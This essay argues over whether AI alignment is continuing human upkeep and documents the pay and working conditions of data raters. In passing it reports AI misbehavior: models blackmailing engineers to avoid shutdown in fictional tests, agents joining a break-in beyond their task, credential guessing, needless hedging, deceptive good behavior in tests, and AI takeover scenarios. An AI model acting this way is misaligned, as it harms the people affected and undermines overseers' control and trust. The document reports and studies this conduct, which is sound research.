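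Interviews and fieldwork of this kind can show that hidden work exists and what it involves, but not how much of it there is across the AI industry or how much worse the systems would behave without it.

### The cost of being seen

Hidden work is easy to cut, but making it visible has drawbacks, as the nurses in Star and Strauss's article found. Over 300 nurses and researchers helped a group at the University of Iowa classify everything nurses do. They wanted nursing to appear in medical records and be recognized as a profession. But a detailed list also adds paperwork, makes nurses easier to monitor, and can take decisions away from experienced staff, so the nurses wanted to keep parts of their work vague. It is reasonable to record that a nurse sat with a dying patient, but less reasonable to specify what the nurse should say.

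The rater would face the same choice. If the company demanded a reason for every rating, the conflict between the guidelines would show up in its data. But the rater would have more to write, a supervisor could check each reason against the guidelines, and asking a colleague for advice might become a breach of procedure. Star and Strauss suggest asking whether a new system spreads its benefits evenly. Software that lets scientists share results faster, for instance, may leave their secretaries with more data to enter.

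Making work visible can have good results when workers have a say in it. Telephone companies often treated operators' work as routine and scripted it second by second. Nardi summarizes Michael Muller's study of directory assistance at US West, an American telephone company. Muller found that operators used considerable knowledge to work out what callers with vague requests needed. Managers had missed this because of their preconceptions, and earlier researchers had missed it because their methods could not detect it. Muller's team then redesigned a partly automated system using a method that lets workers take part in the design. The new version did better with both customers and operators than the first prototype, and it saved time on each call.

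It therefore matters who describes the work, as well as how much of it the description covers. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1995 article *Making Work Visible*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman sees being able to represent one's own work as a form of power. Raters have some of that power if they help write the guidelines, but none if the company only times them.

### Who profits

The time saved by shorter calls at US West could have meant easier shifts for the operators, or fewer operators. Nardi reports that the managers were enthusiastic and calls the savings "the bottom line", but does not mention how the company divided them. That question is the starting point of labor process theory, a Marxist tradition that Harry Braverman revived with his book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). It studies how employers control work and profit from it. Its theorists criticize research on invisible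 work for showing hidden labor without explaining who profits from it.

The criticism applies to the rater's case. The six minutes of searching and asking improve a reward model that belongs to the company, and the company benefits whether or not anyone knows about this work. It may gain even more by finding out, because once the experienced colleague's advice is in the guidelines, someone with less experience and lower pay can apply it.

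Star and Strauss do pay attention to power. They cite the social critic Ivan Illich, who held that the formal economy and its wages depend on unpaid "shadow work". They also warn that software designed without regard to inequality will hurt the people at the bottom. But their practical advice is about software design, not wages or ownership.

The labor process criticism therefore shows that the idea of invisible work is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. One would have to look at contracts, prices and who owns the model to find out who profits from the rater's judgment. But one would not learn from them that two guidelines had conflicted, which an engineer would need to know if the model later began adding unnecessary warnings to its answers.

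## The argument that alignment is continuing upkeep

The rater who spent six minutes on a painkiller question was filling a gap between two guidelines. Raters, policy staff and engineers fill many such gaps, but that alone does not show that a model's alignment depends on them. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Nobody can fully specify in advance what counts as good behavior.
2. After a model's release, its users, its uses and the norms around it change.
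3. Each correction can disturb behavior that was acceptable before.
4. People close the resulting gaps, and without their work the model's behavior would stop being acceptable.

Therefore, a deployed model's alignment results partly from continuing work, though the original training may account for most of it.

### A weak and a strong reading

The claim that alignment is continuing upkeep has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, alignment is a condition that upkeep maintains, as painting helps keep a steel bridge sound. An inspector can check the bridge on a day when nobody is painting it. On the strong reading, alignment consists of the upkeep itself, so there is no separate condition to inspect.

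*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends something close to the strong reading. It compares alignment to marriage, raising children and running an economy, which people maintain but never finish. McKinlay and colleagues, in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also describe alignment as a process that people and machines have to keep adjusting throughout a system's life.

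LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise calls talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake, but for a different reason. A model can suit its developer but fail the people it affects, so there are many alignment problems rather than one to solve. LaCroix still asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. On this view, alignment is a matter of degree, which fits the weak reading better.

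The two readings need different things from the premises:

| Premise | Alignment needs upkeep (weak) | Alignment is upkeep (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incomplete specification | Explains why gaps appear | Needed in a stronger form: no standard exists until people work it out |
| 2. Changing conditions | Keeps the work from running out | Needed, because people could reach a fixed target once and stop |
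| 3. Disturbing corrections | Optional, but adds to the work | Optional |
| 4. People close the gaps | Needed | Needed in a stronger form: the work makes up alignment and does not merely preserve it |

As written, the four premises do not establish the strong reading. A company's staff could work hard on a model that still gives dangerous medical advice, so a model can receive plenty of upkeep without being well aligned. A defender could say that only successful upkeep counts, but they would then need a standard of success, which is the separate condition that the strong reading denies.

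The defender's best reply is that the process sets the standard. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) discusses such a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling, who would align AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead of with a fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that people must then define a fair process. Even if they could, an inspector could still check whether the model follows the resulting principles, so the weak reading is the one worth defending.

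### Why specifications stay incomplete

A company that wants to specify good behavior has to decide whose wishes count, find out what those people want and predict what the model's actions will lead to. In Großmann's example of how prediction can fail, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding. The same help could now be dangerous, but nobody could have written a rule about a pathogen that did not yet exist. Gerson and Star's argument that nobody can fully specify a job in advance applies here.

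Critics might reply that nobody needs a perfect specification, and van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) agree. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, they conclude that robots that keep learning after release will always show some misaligned behavior. They compare this to a playground, where children will fall, so the builder limits the height and softens the ground. They want the remaining risk to be limited, justified and open to revision, a modest aim that maintenance shares.

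The premise is false for some narrow systems. LaCroix cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its makers could state its goal precisely, and few people had conflicting interests in the result. A chatbot that answers questions about medicine, law and marriage is at the other extreme. The argument is about general-purpose models, and it weakens as a model's job narrows.

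The premise could also become true by definition. If staff decide only after a complaint that the model's behavior was "unintended", every complaint will seem to confirm that the specification was incomplete. Großmann compares this to hindsight in negligence law, where courts are supposed to judge an action by what people could have known at the time. A company can avoid the problem by writing down what it wants before it sees the results, which is one use of a behavior specification.

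### What changes after release

Alignment training that was once adequate can stop being adequate when a model's use changes, as Anthropic found with Claude 4. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's training against harmful behavior had consisted of ordinary chats. This was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models worked as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found the problem in tests, so it is not evidence that users were harmed.

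A model's surroundings can matter as much as its use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, by Vishwarupe and colleagues, puts the point in a formula:

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

B is the deployed system's behavior, M is the model's weights, S is the prompt, tools, memory and interface around the model, and C is the context, including who uses and supervises the system. In the paper's example, two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other has the model request the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. Although the weights are identical, only the second system detects that it lacks information it needs.

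The researchers then tested three models in four setups, producing 180 transcripts. Trained coders scored how well each answer helped a user check it, from 0 to 2. A prompt that asked for this kind of help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2, but GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A hospital that kept the prompt and changed the model could therefore lose this help without noticing. The hospital would not learn of the loss from standard tests either, because none of the 16 benchmarks the researchers examined measured whether answers help users check them.

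AI can also change the norms by which people judge it. Großmann calls this "performative target shift" and suggests, for example, that people who talk to AI systems every day may come to accept more independent behavior from them. This makes upkeep harder to evaluate, since complaints about a behavior may stop because the company fixed it or because people got used to it.

The argument could hold without premise 3, that corrections disturb other behavior, because changing conditions would still create new gaps. But if corrections had no side effects, staff could work through a list of known faults and expect it to get shorter. Mythos 5.1's guessing of login credentials spread beyond the faulty exercises, which suggests that training in one setting can change behavior in others.

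### Who closes the gaps

Premise 4 is that people close gaps and that behavior would become unacceptable if they stopped. The records of OpenAI and Anthropic show that the first claim is true. The second is much harder to test because companies don't leave popular models unattended. Because model weights do not wear out, the second claim depends on premise 2, that conditions change.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to study when alignment would lapse. In the model, an "aligned" AI spends some of its resources on helping people, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on copying itself. Self-directed systems therefore have more resources for copying, which could let them take over. But copies of an AI share weights and computers, so a single failure can bring down many of them at once. If people prefer to restore the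 systems that helped them, aligned systems are more likely to recover from such a failure.

This protection works only if people are good enough at telling helpful systems from selfish ones and AI still needs people to restore it. If people are too inaccurate, or AI can restore itself too easily, selection favors no alignment at all. People may also stop checking, because those who check bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Alignment imposed through restrictions can erode once the restrictions end. These results follow from the model's assumptions and concern competing populations over many generations. They describe one way alignment could lapse without human work, but do not show that it would happen to a particular chatbot.

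Other researchers want to reduce how much correction is needed by building better institutions. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, compare training on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and they think this approach cannot work for billions of AI agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which agents fill defined roles that check one another. In a courtroom, for example, the roles of judge and attorney stay the same whoever fills them. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly treats alignment as a property of a whole system of agents, but retains training on human feedback.

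In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) asks how to align a system without perpetual correction from outside. Chai compares current training to a city that keeps order only by posting police everywhere, and would prefer one where property rights and conventions make good behavior more advantageous than bad. In Chai's design, an AI consists of modules that compete for computing resources, and a module that makes up facts loses resources because it damages the others' work. Chai still calls human oversight "a permanent structural requirement". People would rarely redesign the modules and only occasionally change the rules between them, but they would monitor the balance continuously.

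Even this attempt to escape constant correction supports the weak reading. The design is theoretical and rests largely on Chai's own earlier manuscripts, so how much correction it would save is unknown. LaCroix's list of useful institutions is more familiar and includes safety review boards, audits, incident reports and public consultations. Institutions can replace many small corrections with one change to a rule, but people still have to run and maintain them.

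### Could good motives replace correction?

A decent new employee can act well without a rule for every situation. If training could give a model sound motives, the model might do the same in new situations, and an incomplete specification would matter much less.

Kutasov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

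The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations looked very different from the tests, but they worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

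A defender of upkeep can point out that this success was a repair. Staff noticed a failure, worked out why it happened, compared many sets of training data and checked the results. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent. The model's good reasons therefore came partly from the policy staff's continuing work on the constitution.

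The objector can reasonably answer that teaching reasons seems to fix many situations at once, including some nobody thought of, so a company should need fewer repairs as its methods improve. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that blackmail-type misbehavior has stayed near zero since Sonnet 4.5. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also observes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not enough to match the higher stakes.

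Current models' motives are not yet sound enough to settle the matter. Lo and Zhao recount that during an OpenAI test in 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation that Großmann quotes, one agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". These agents had enough information to see the problem, so a more detailed rule might not have helped.

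Another difficulty is that models that behave well alone may behave worse together. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Organizations of these models met business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethics. The experiment did not establish that each model had sound motives, but it does suggest that someone should monitor the group as well as test its members.

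### Motives and behavior

Another objection is that if alignment means sound motives, upkeep such as a filter or a rollback contains a misaligned model without aligning it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* considers AI systems that could seize power from people if they tried. Such systems need motives good enough that they reject the chance.

Nobody can safely test this by giving a system a real chance and watching. Developers have to infer from behavior in safe situations what a system will do in dangerous ones, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". He does not think such inferences are hopeless, since he is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him, though Bob has never had the opportunity. But an AI may be harder to understand than Bob, and it may behave well in tests to gain trust.

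A defender of upkeep can reply that the argument's conclusion is about behavior, not motives. The defender can add that retraining can also improve motives, and that years of maintenance records may help researchers recognize bad ones. The first point is correct, but it is a large concession, because a sound model and a deceptive one could leave the same maintenance records for years. If so, the company couldn't tell which one it had from any number of successful repairs.

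Some of the disagreement is about words. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people often disagree about both what they are trying to align and what would make it aligned. On one common view, an AI is aligned if it reliably carries out its tasks. This makes alignment hard to distinguish from ability, so much upkeep would be capability work. Whichever definition is used, the practical question is still whether good behavior under supervision is enough evidence to give a system more power.

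### If AI takes over the work

Some problems only have to be solved once. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people do not have to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, by themselves. They only have to build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That AI could then work out the rest. Claude already writes almost all of the research code on Leike's team and does most of the transcript reading.

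Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from achieving lasting security. In his limited sense, people solve the problem if they build superintelligent agents and become able to obtain the main benefits of the agents' abilities, without AI systems having escaped human control. "Permanent safety" would mean that AI systems could never escape afterwards. The limited solution does not guarantee safety even for the next few decades, since a more reckless developer might still build a dangerous system. Carlsmith accepts this because the limited solution would give people safe and very capable help with later problems. He thinks that trying to secure the whole future in advance asks too much.

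With this distinction, someone can believe both that alignment is solvable and that it needs upkeep. Engineers solved powered flight, and airlines still employ mechanics. Each more powerful generation of AI would bring new situations that nobody could safely test. Carlsmith counts each step into such situations as a new attempt, though earlier successes would make the attempt easier. Leike also writes that people have to keep doing the work.

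But people might not always do this work. A commenter on *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* asks why an automated system that was good at managing, maintaining and negotiating would not itself count as the solution. This is a strong reply because it accepts all the post's comparisons with marriage and economics, yet still gives people a way to finish their part while AI continues the maintenance.

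A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* gives the best answer. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If one model, or several closely related ones, did all the research, the same mistakes might recur throughout it, with no independent group to catch them. Research also involves too many small judgments, from how to organize code to which results look interesting, for people to check them all. This is a reason for people to keep checking independently for now, but it doesn't prove that they always must, since a future system might be better at finding its own errors than any human reviewer.

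### The premise in dispute

The dispute is over premise 4. People who expect sound motives or automated research to solve alignment can accept that specifications are incomplete, that the world changes and that corrections have side effects, but they doubt that AI behavior would become unacceptable without human work. A model that cared about what people want could ask them when norms changed, and a trustworthy AI researcher could repair the next model.

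For current models, the premise is well supported. Staff found and closed the gap that opened when Claude began to use tools, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could not be trusted to correct themselves. It is unclear whether the premise will hold for later models, and theory can do little to settle the question. A company could test it more directly by writing down what a model should do, leaving the model uncorrected for a year while its uses change, and having outsiders score its behavior at the start and the end. Doing this with a popular chatbot would put its users at risk, so the company would have to begin with a small group of volunteers and low-stakes tasks.

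## Raters: the people whose judgments train the model

Rating is a good test of whether alignment depends on continuing human work. If AI systems can judge answers as well as human raters can, the case for seeing alignment as upkeep done by people is weaker.

### From comparisons to behavior

Training on comparisons usually rests on the formula from the painkiller case, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. It also works in reverse, from raters' choices to scores. If P(A ≻ B) is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the gap between their scores is:

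$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

Suppose many raters compare two answers to a simple question. Answer A opens with a warning that experts disagree, and answer B just gives the answer. If 73 percent of raters prefer A, the gap between the two answers' reward scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. The company then edits its guidelines to tell raters not to reward caution when the answer is clear. If support for A falls to 60 percent, the gap shrinks by more than half, to ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, even though only 13 raters in 100 changed their choice.

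Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the training software computed a penalty, called the loss, from the score of the answer the contractor preferred (r_w) and the score of the other (r_l). The fraction is the chance that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the contractor's choice:

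$$\text{loss} = -\ln\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

With a gap of 0.99, the loss is 0.31 for each rater who chose A and 1.31 for each rater who chose B. A wider gap would lower the first figure but raise the second. The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A equals the share of raters who chose it, so 73 percent support for A leads to a gap of 0.99.

Companies rarely ask many raters about the same pair of answers. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. The reward model then has to use raters' choices about similar answers to estimate how raters would split on a given pair.

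The last stage is reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. These are only an approximation, and the language model could learn to exploit their mistakes. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In simplified form, training maximizes the average of:

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the chance that the model now gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same chance for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best balance, the odds of A against B equal the starting odds multiplied by e raised to the power (r_A − r_B)/β. The table applies this to a model that can give only A or B and was at first equally likely to give either.

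| Strength of penalty (β) | How often the model gives A if 73% of raters prefer it | How often the model gives A if 60% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 69% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 98% |

When β is 1, the model's answers split in the same proportions as the raters' judgments. With a weaker penalty, the model favors the majority's choice more strongly than the raters did, and when β is 0.1 it gives A almost every time in both cases. The guideline edit would then hardly change the model's behavior unless it reduced support for A to below half. Real training involves many possible answers and several reward signals, and it doesn't fully reach the optimum assumed here. Still, a model can behave much more uniformly than its raters' judgments would suggest.

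### InstructGPT's 40 labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Candidates had to recognize sensitive content, rank answers much as the researchers did and write careful replies to delicate prompts. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own labels and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but they made the final choice subjectively. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with it.

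The labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI hired a second group without the screening test and did not use their ratings for training. That group agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so screening does not seem to explain the agreement. These figures measure how often two raters agree, not the share of raters who prefer the more popular response. If 73 percent of raters prefer A, two raters picked at random will agree only about 61 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). For them to agree 73 percent of the time, raters would have to divide about 84 to 16 on every pair of responses.

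In the experiments behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers agreed with Scale AI's labelers only 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Companies now often select raters for agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes screening that keeps only labelers who agree closely with experts. This makes the data more consistent but also removes people who disagree with the experts for good reasons.

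InstructGPT's researchers influenced the ratings too. They answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. They told labelers to put helpfulness first when rating training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. They stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because labelers had to guess too much about how people would use the answer.

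The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model answered that there were too many factors to predict the result. The researchers did not test their explanation, but it fits the way a reward model learns. A model trained on ratings that favor caution may also reward caution where the labelers would have thought it inappropriate.

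The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had warned that it is "perilous" to let the same labelers train a model and judge it, since the model may simply have learned their quirks. OpenAI's second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which partly answers this worry. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and the training labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say that they aligned the model with a particular group, mainly their labelers and themselves, and not with "human values" in general.

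### Low-paid raters in Kenya and the United States

Rating and related data work have since become a large industry. More than 900,000 freelancers use Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). The number active at any one time is unclear.

Much of the lowest-paid work goes to poorer countries. Just Tech, a program of the Social Science Research Council, puts pay for outsourced workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa below $2 an hour. In Nairobi, nearly everyone Koebler (2026) spoke to for *'AI Is African Intelligence'* had labeled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had. Sama, an American company with an office there, has worked for Meta and OpenAI and has faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and workers' post-traumatic stress.

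One of the people Koebler met, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day labeling pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job posing as an AI companion and exchanging sexual messages with lonely people. After months of this he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and he eventually stopped working for AI companies. Neither job involved comparing a chatbot's answers, but data-work companies often offer several kinds of task, and a labeler may not be able to choose among them.

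Conditions can also be poor in rich countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 in-depth interviews. The union, part of the Communications Workers of America, released it in September with the advocacy group TechEquity. Workers earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of them relied on public assistance, and only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

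The wage does not cover all the time workers spend on the job. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits unpaid for another eight averages less than $12 an hour.

Some of these conditions could affect the ratings. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. 87 percent of workers said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. A hurried rater may choose the answer that looks better over the one that is better, and the reward model would learn from that choice. But the survey measured workers' opinions, not the accuracy of their ratings. TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* also described participation as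 voluntary, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The figures are good evidence that these conditions exist, but not of how common they are.

Companies dispute some accounts of low pay. Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage in the countries where it operates and offers mental-health support. Outlier workers in several countries told AlgorithmWatch that their training and meetings were mostly unpaid, and that counting those hours brought their pay down to about $4 or $5 an hour. Both accounts could be true if Scale AI counts only the hours it pays for. TIME also describes a study of 250 workers across such platforms, in which unpaid time took up 26.8 percent of their working hours.

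### Professionals who write criteria

AI companies also began to hire lawyers, doctors, scientists and writers. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of them for The Verge, and one told him that the work was "the gig economy to the very extreme", according to Longreads. A Chinese version of his feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains that companies wanted them because chatbots trained on ordinary ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies paid professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

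Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment company, became one of the largest suppliers of such professionals. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). These contractors used detailed lists of criteria, called rubrics, to grade AI systems on tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion and its competitor Surge AI at $25 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

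By November 2026 such companies were recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more, according to Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026). *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or 80 minutes' pay at $100 an hour, so few contractors can be earning that rate for a full working day. Many of them took the work because they had few alternatives. *Humans in the machine* (bianet, 2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

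### Layoffs and the end of Mechanical Turk

The suppliers depend on a few large clients, and workers can lose their income when a client leaves. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, stopped using Scale AI, although it told Fortune (2025) that it had already been looking for suppliers of more specialized data. A month later Scale AI cut 200 employees, about 14 percent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. OODAloop reports that the company's interim chief executive blamed overhiring.

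Scale AI then turned toward other customers. In July 2026 it appointed a former Google Cloud executive as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets the appointment as a move toward selling AI to businesses. That December the company cut dozens more jobs, this time on the team that helps AI labs refine their models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

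On September 30, 2026, Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where clients had posted small online tasks since 2005. Krista Pawloski, who began working there in 2008, describes it in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times. She tagged photographs with keywords, spent a day saying "Hey Google" into a microphone and helped train AI to find brick kilns in satellite images. Clients could refuse to pay for finished work without giving a reason. UCLA Anderson Review reports that US legislators cited an estimated median wage of $1.77 an hour on the site. Pawloski does not think demand for data work ended with Mechanical Turk. She says Amazon had been withdrawing for years while competitors such as Outlier and Mercor took its business.

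### Organizing and surveillance

Mechanical Turk's workers were anonymous to clients and to each other, but they still organized. In 2008 two student researchers, Lily Irani and Six Silberman, created Turkopticon, a site where workers could rate clients. It grew into a worker-run organization, with Pawloski as one of its lead organizers. It collected more than half a million reviews and in recent years helped over 1,000 workers contest mistaken suspensions.

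Asia became secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and benefits, better mental health services and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want US workers to be able to bargain together without breaching such agreements. Confidentiality also matters for alignment, because a rater who notices that two guidelines conflict but can't discuss the project with outsiders can report the problem only to a supervisor who may never reply.

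Suppliers watch raters closely. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in four countries. It alleges that up to 19 trackers follow workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, researchers found that the records could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that regulators had not established any wrongdoing. Even a complete recording would miss the invisible part of the work, such as a rater's reasons for a choice.

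### Production or maintenance?

Whether rating counts as maintenance depends on the project. A worker whom 凤凰网 calls Katya had two very different projects at Mercor. Katya had lost work in content marketing to AI.

On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote sample requests to a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Nobody told her whose AI the material was for or why the client wanted it. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. The workers were producing new training material, not checking or correcting a system in use. Much of this was probably capability work too, since the aim seems to have been a chatbot that could do professional work.

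A few days later Mercor offered Katya another project, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She now graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. She judged whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. This was much closer to maintenance, because the chatbot was already working and had a standard to meet. Her grades were part of its upkeep if the client kept using them to find and correct bad behavior, but not if the client used them only to train a different model. Katya could not tell from the task itself which the client was doing.

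Rating can be ongoing maintenance for a company even when each rater's job is temporary. When Mercor ended a project for Meta in which contractors had ranked models' answers, among other tasks, it told Business Insider that the work was "temporary, project-based". But a city that hires a different crew each spring to fill potholes is still maintaining its roads. The InstructGPT paper describes a similar cycle, in which labelers compare answers from the current best model, engineers train a new reward model and then a new language model, and the process can start again.

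Rating is therefore maintenance when a company keeps collecting new judgments of a deployed model and acts on them. The professional work of 2025 and 2026 seems to include more production than maintenance. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes one case in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering questions such as how to test thousands of genetic variants on a budget under $50,000. Each answer took about two hours. Good answers could make a model better at biology without improving its behavior.

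The way companies buy ratings suits production better than upkeep. Xerox's technicians became good at repairs by exchanging stories over years, but when a rating project closes after a few days, several hundred people who have just learned where its guidelines are unclear take that knowledge with them. This matters little if the company only wanted a fixed batch of data, but if it wants to grade live conversations consistently from year to year, each new group of raters has to discover the same unclear points again.

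### Can AI models replace raters?

AI already does much of the judging that raters once did, as in constitutional AI. The Bradley–Terry formula works the same way whether a person or a model makes the choices. An AI grader is also fast enough to judge millions of answers, which no company could afford to pay people to read.

Rubrics allow a similar division of labor. Suppose a doctor writes one for the painkiller question, in which the user wanted only a name. An answer gets 5 points for naming acetaminophen, 3 for warning against aspirin and ibuprofen, 2 for mentioning emergency care after a fall, and 1 for giving only the name. An AI grader can then score any number of answers, giving the bare name 6 points and the answer with both warnings 10. Because the doctor has already settled the conflict between the guidelines, nobody has to search for a rule or ask a colleague.

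But someone had to choose the points. If brevity had been worth 6 points instead of 1, the bare name would have won by 11 to 10. A doctor who misjudges the importance of brevity affects every answer the grader scores, whereas a rater who does so affects one comparison. AI graders therefore replace people much more in applying criteria than in choosing them.

People also have to check the graders, and agreement rates help only to a point. If human raters agree with one another about 75 percent of the time, a grader that agrees with them 75 percent of the time is doing about as well as another rater. It might be better than the people, but the agreement rate can't show that. Having a second AI model check the first is cheaper, but the two may make the same mistakes.

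Companies still pay for human judgment, and even Anthropic hires crowd workers. In 2025 Mercor told Business Insider that it paid over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors. By August 2026 it was paying more than $4 million a day to a similar number. It also plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to serve Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

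Scale AI lost clients for reasons unrelated to AI graders, so its layoffs are poor evidence that machines have replaced raters. Mercor's growth shows that companies want expert data, but much of that data probably goes into capability work, so the growth does not show that a deployed model would start to misbehave without raters. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36 percent of raters believed that they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

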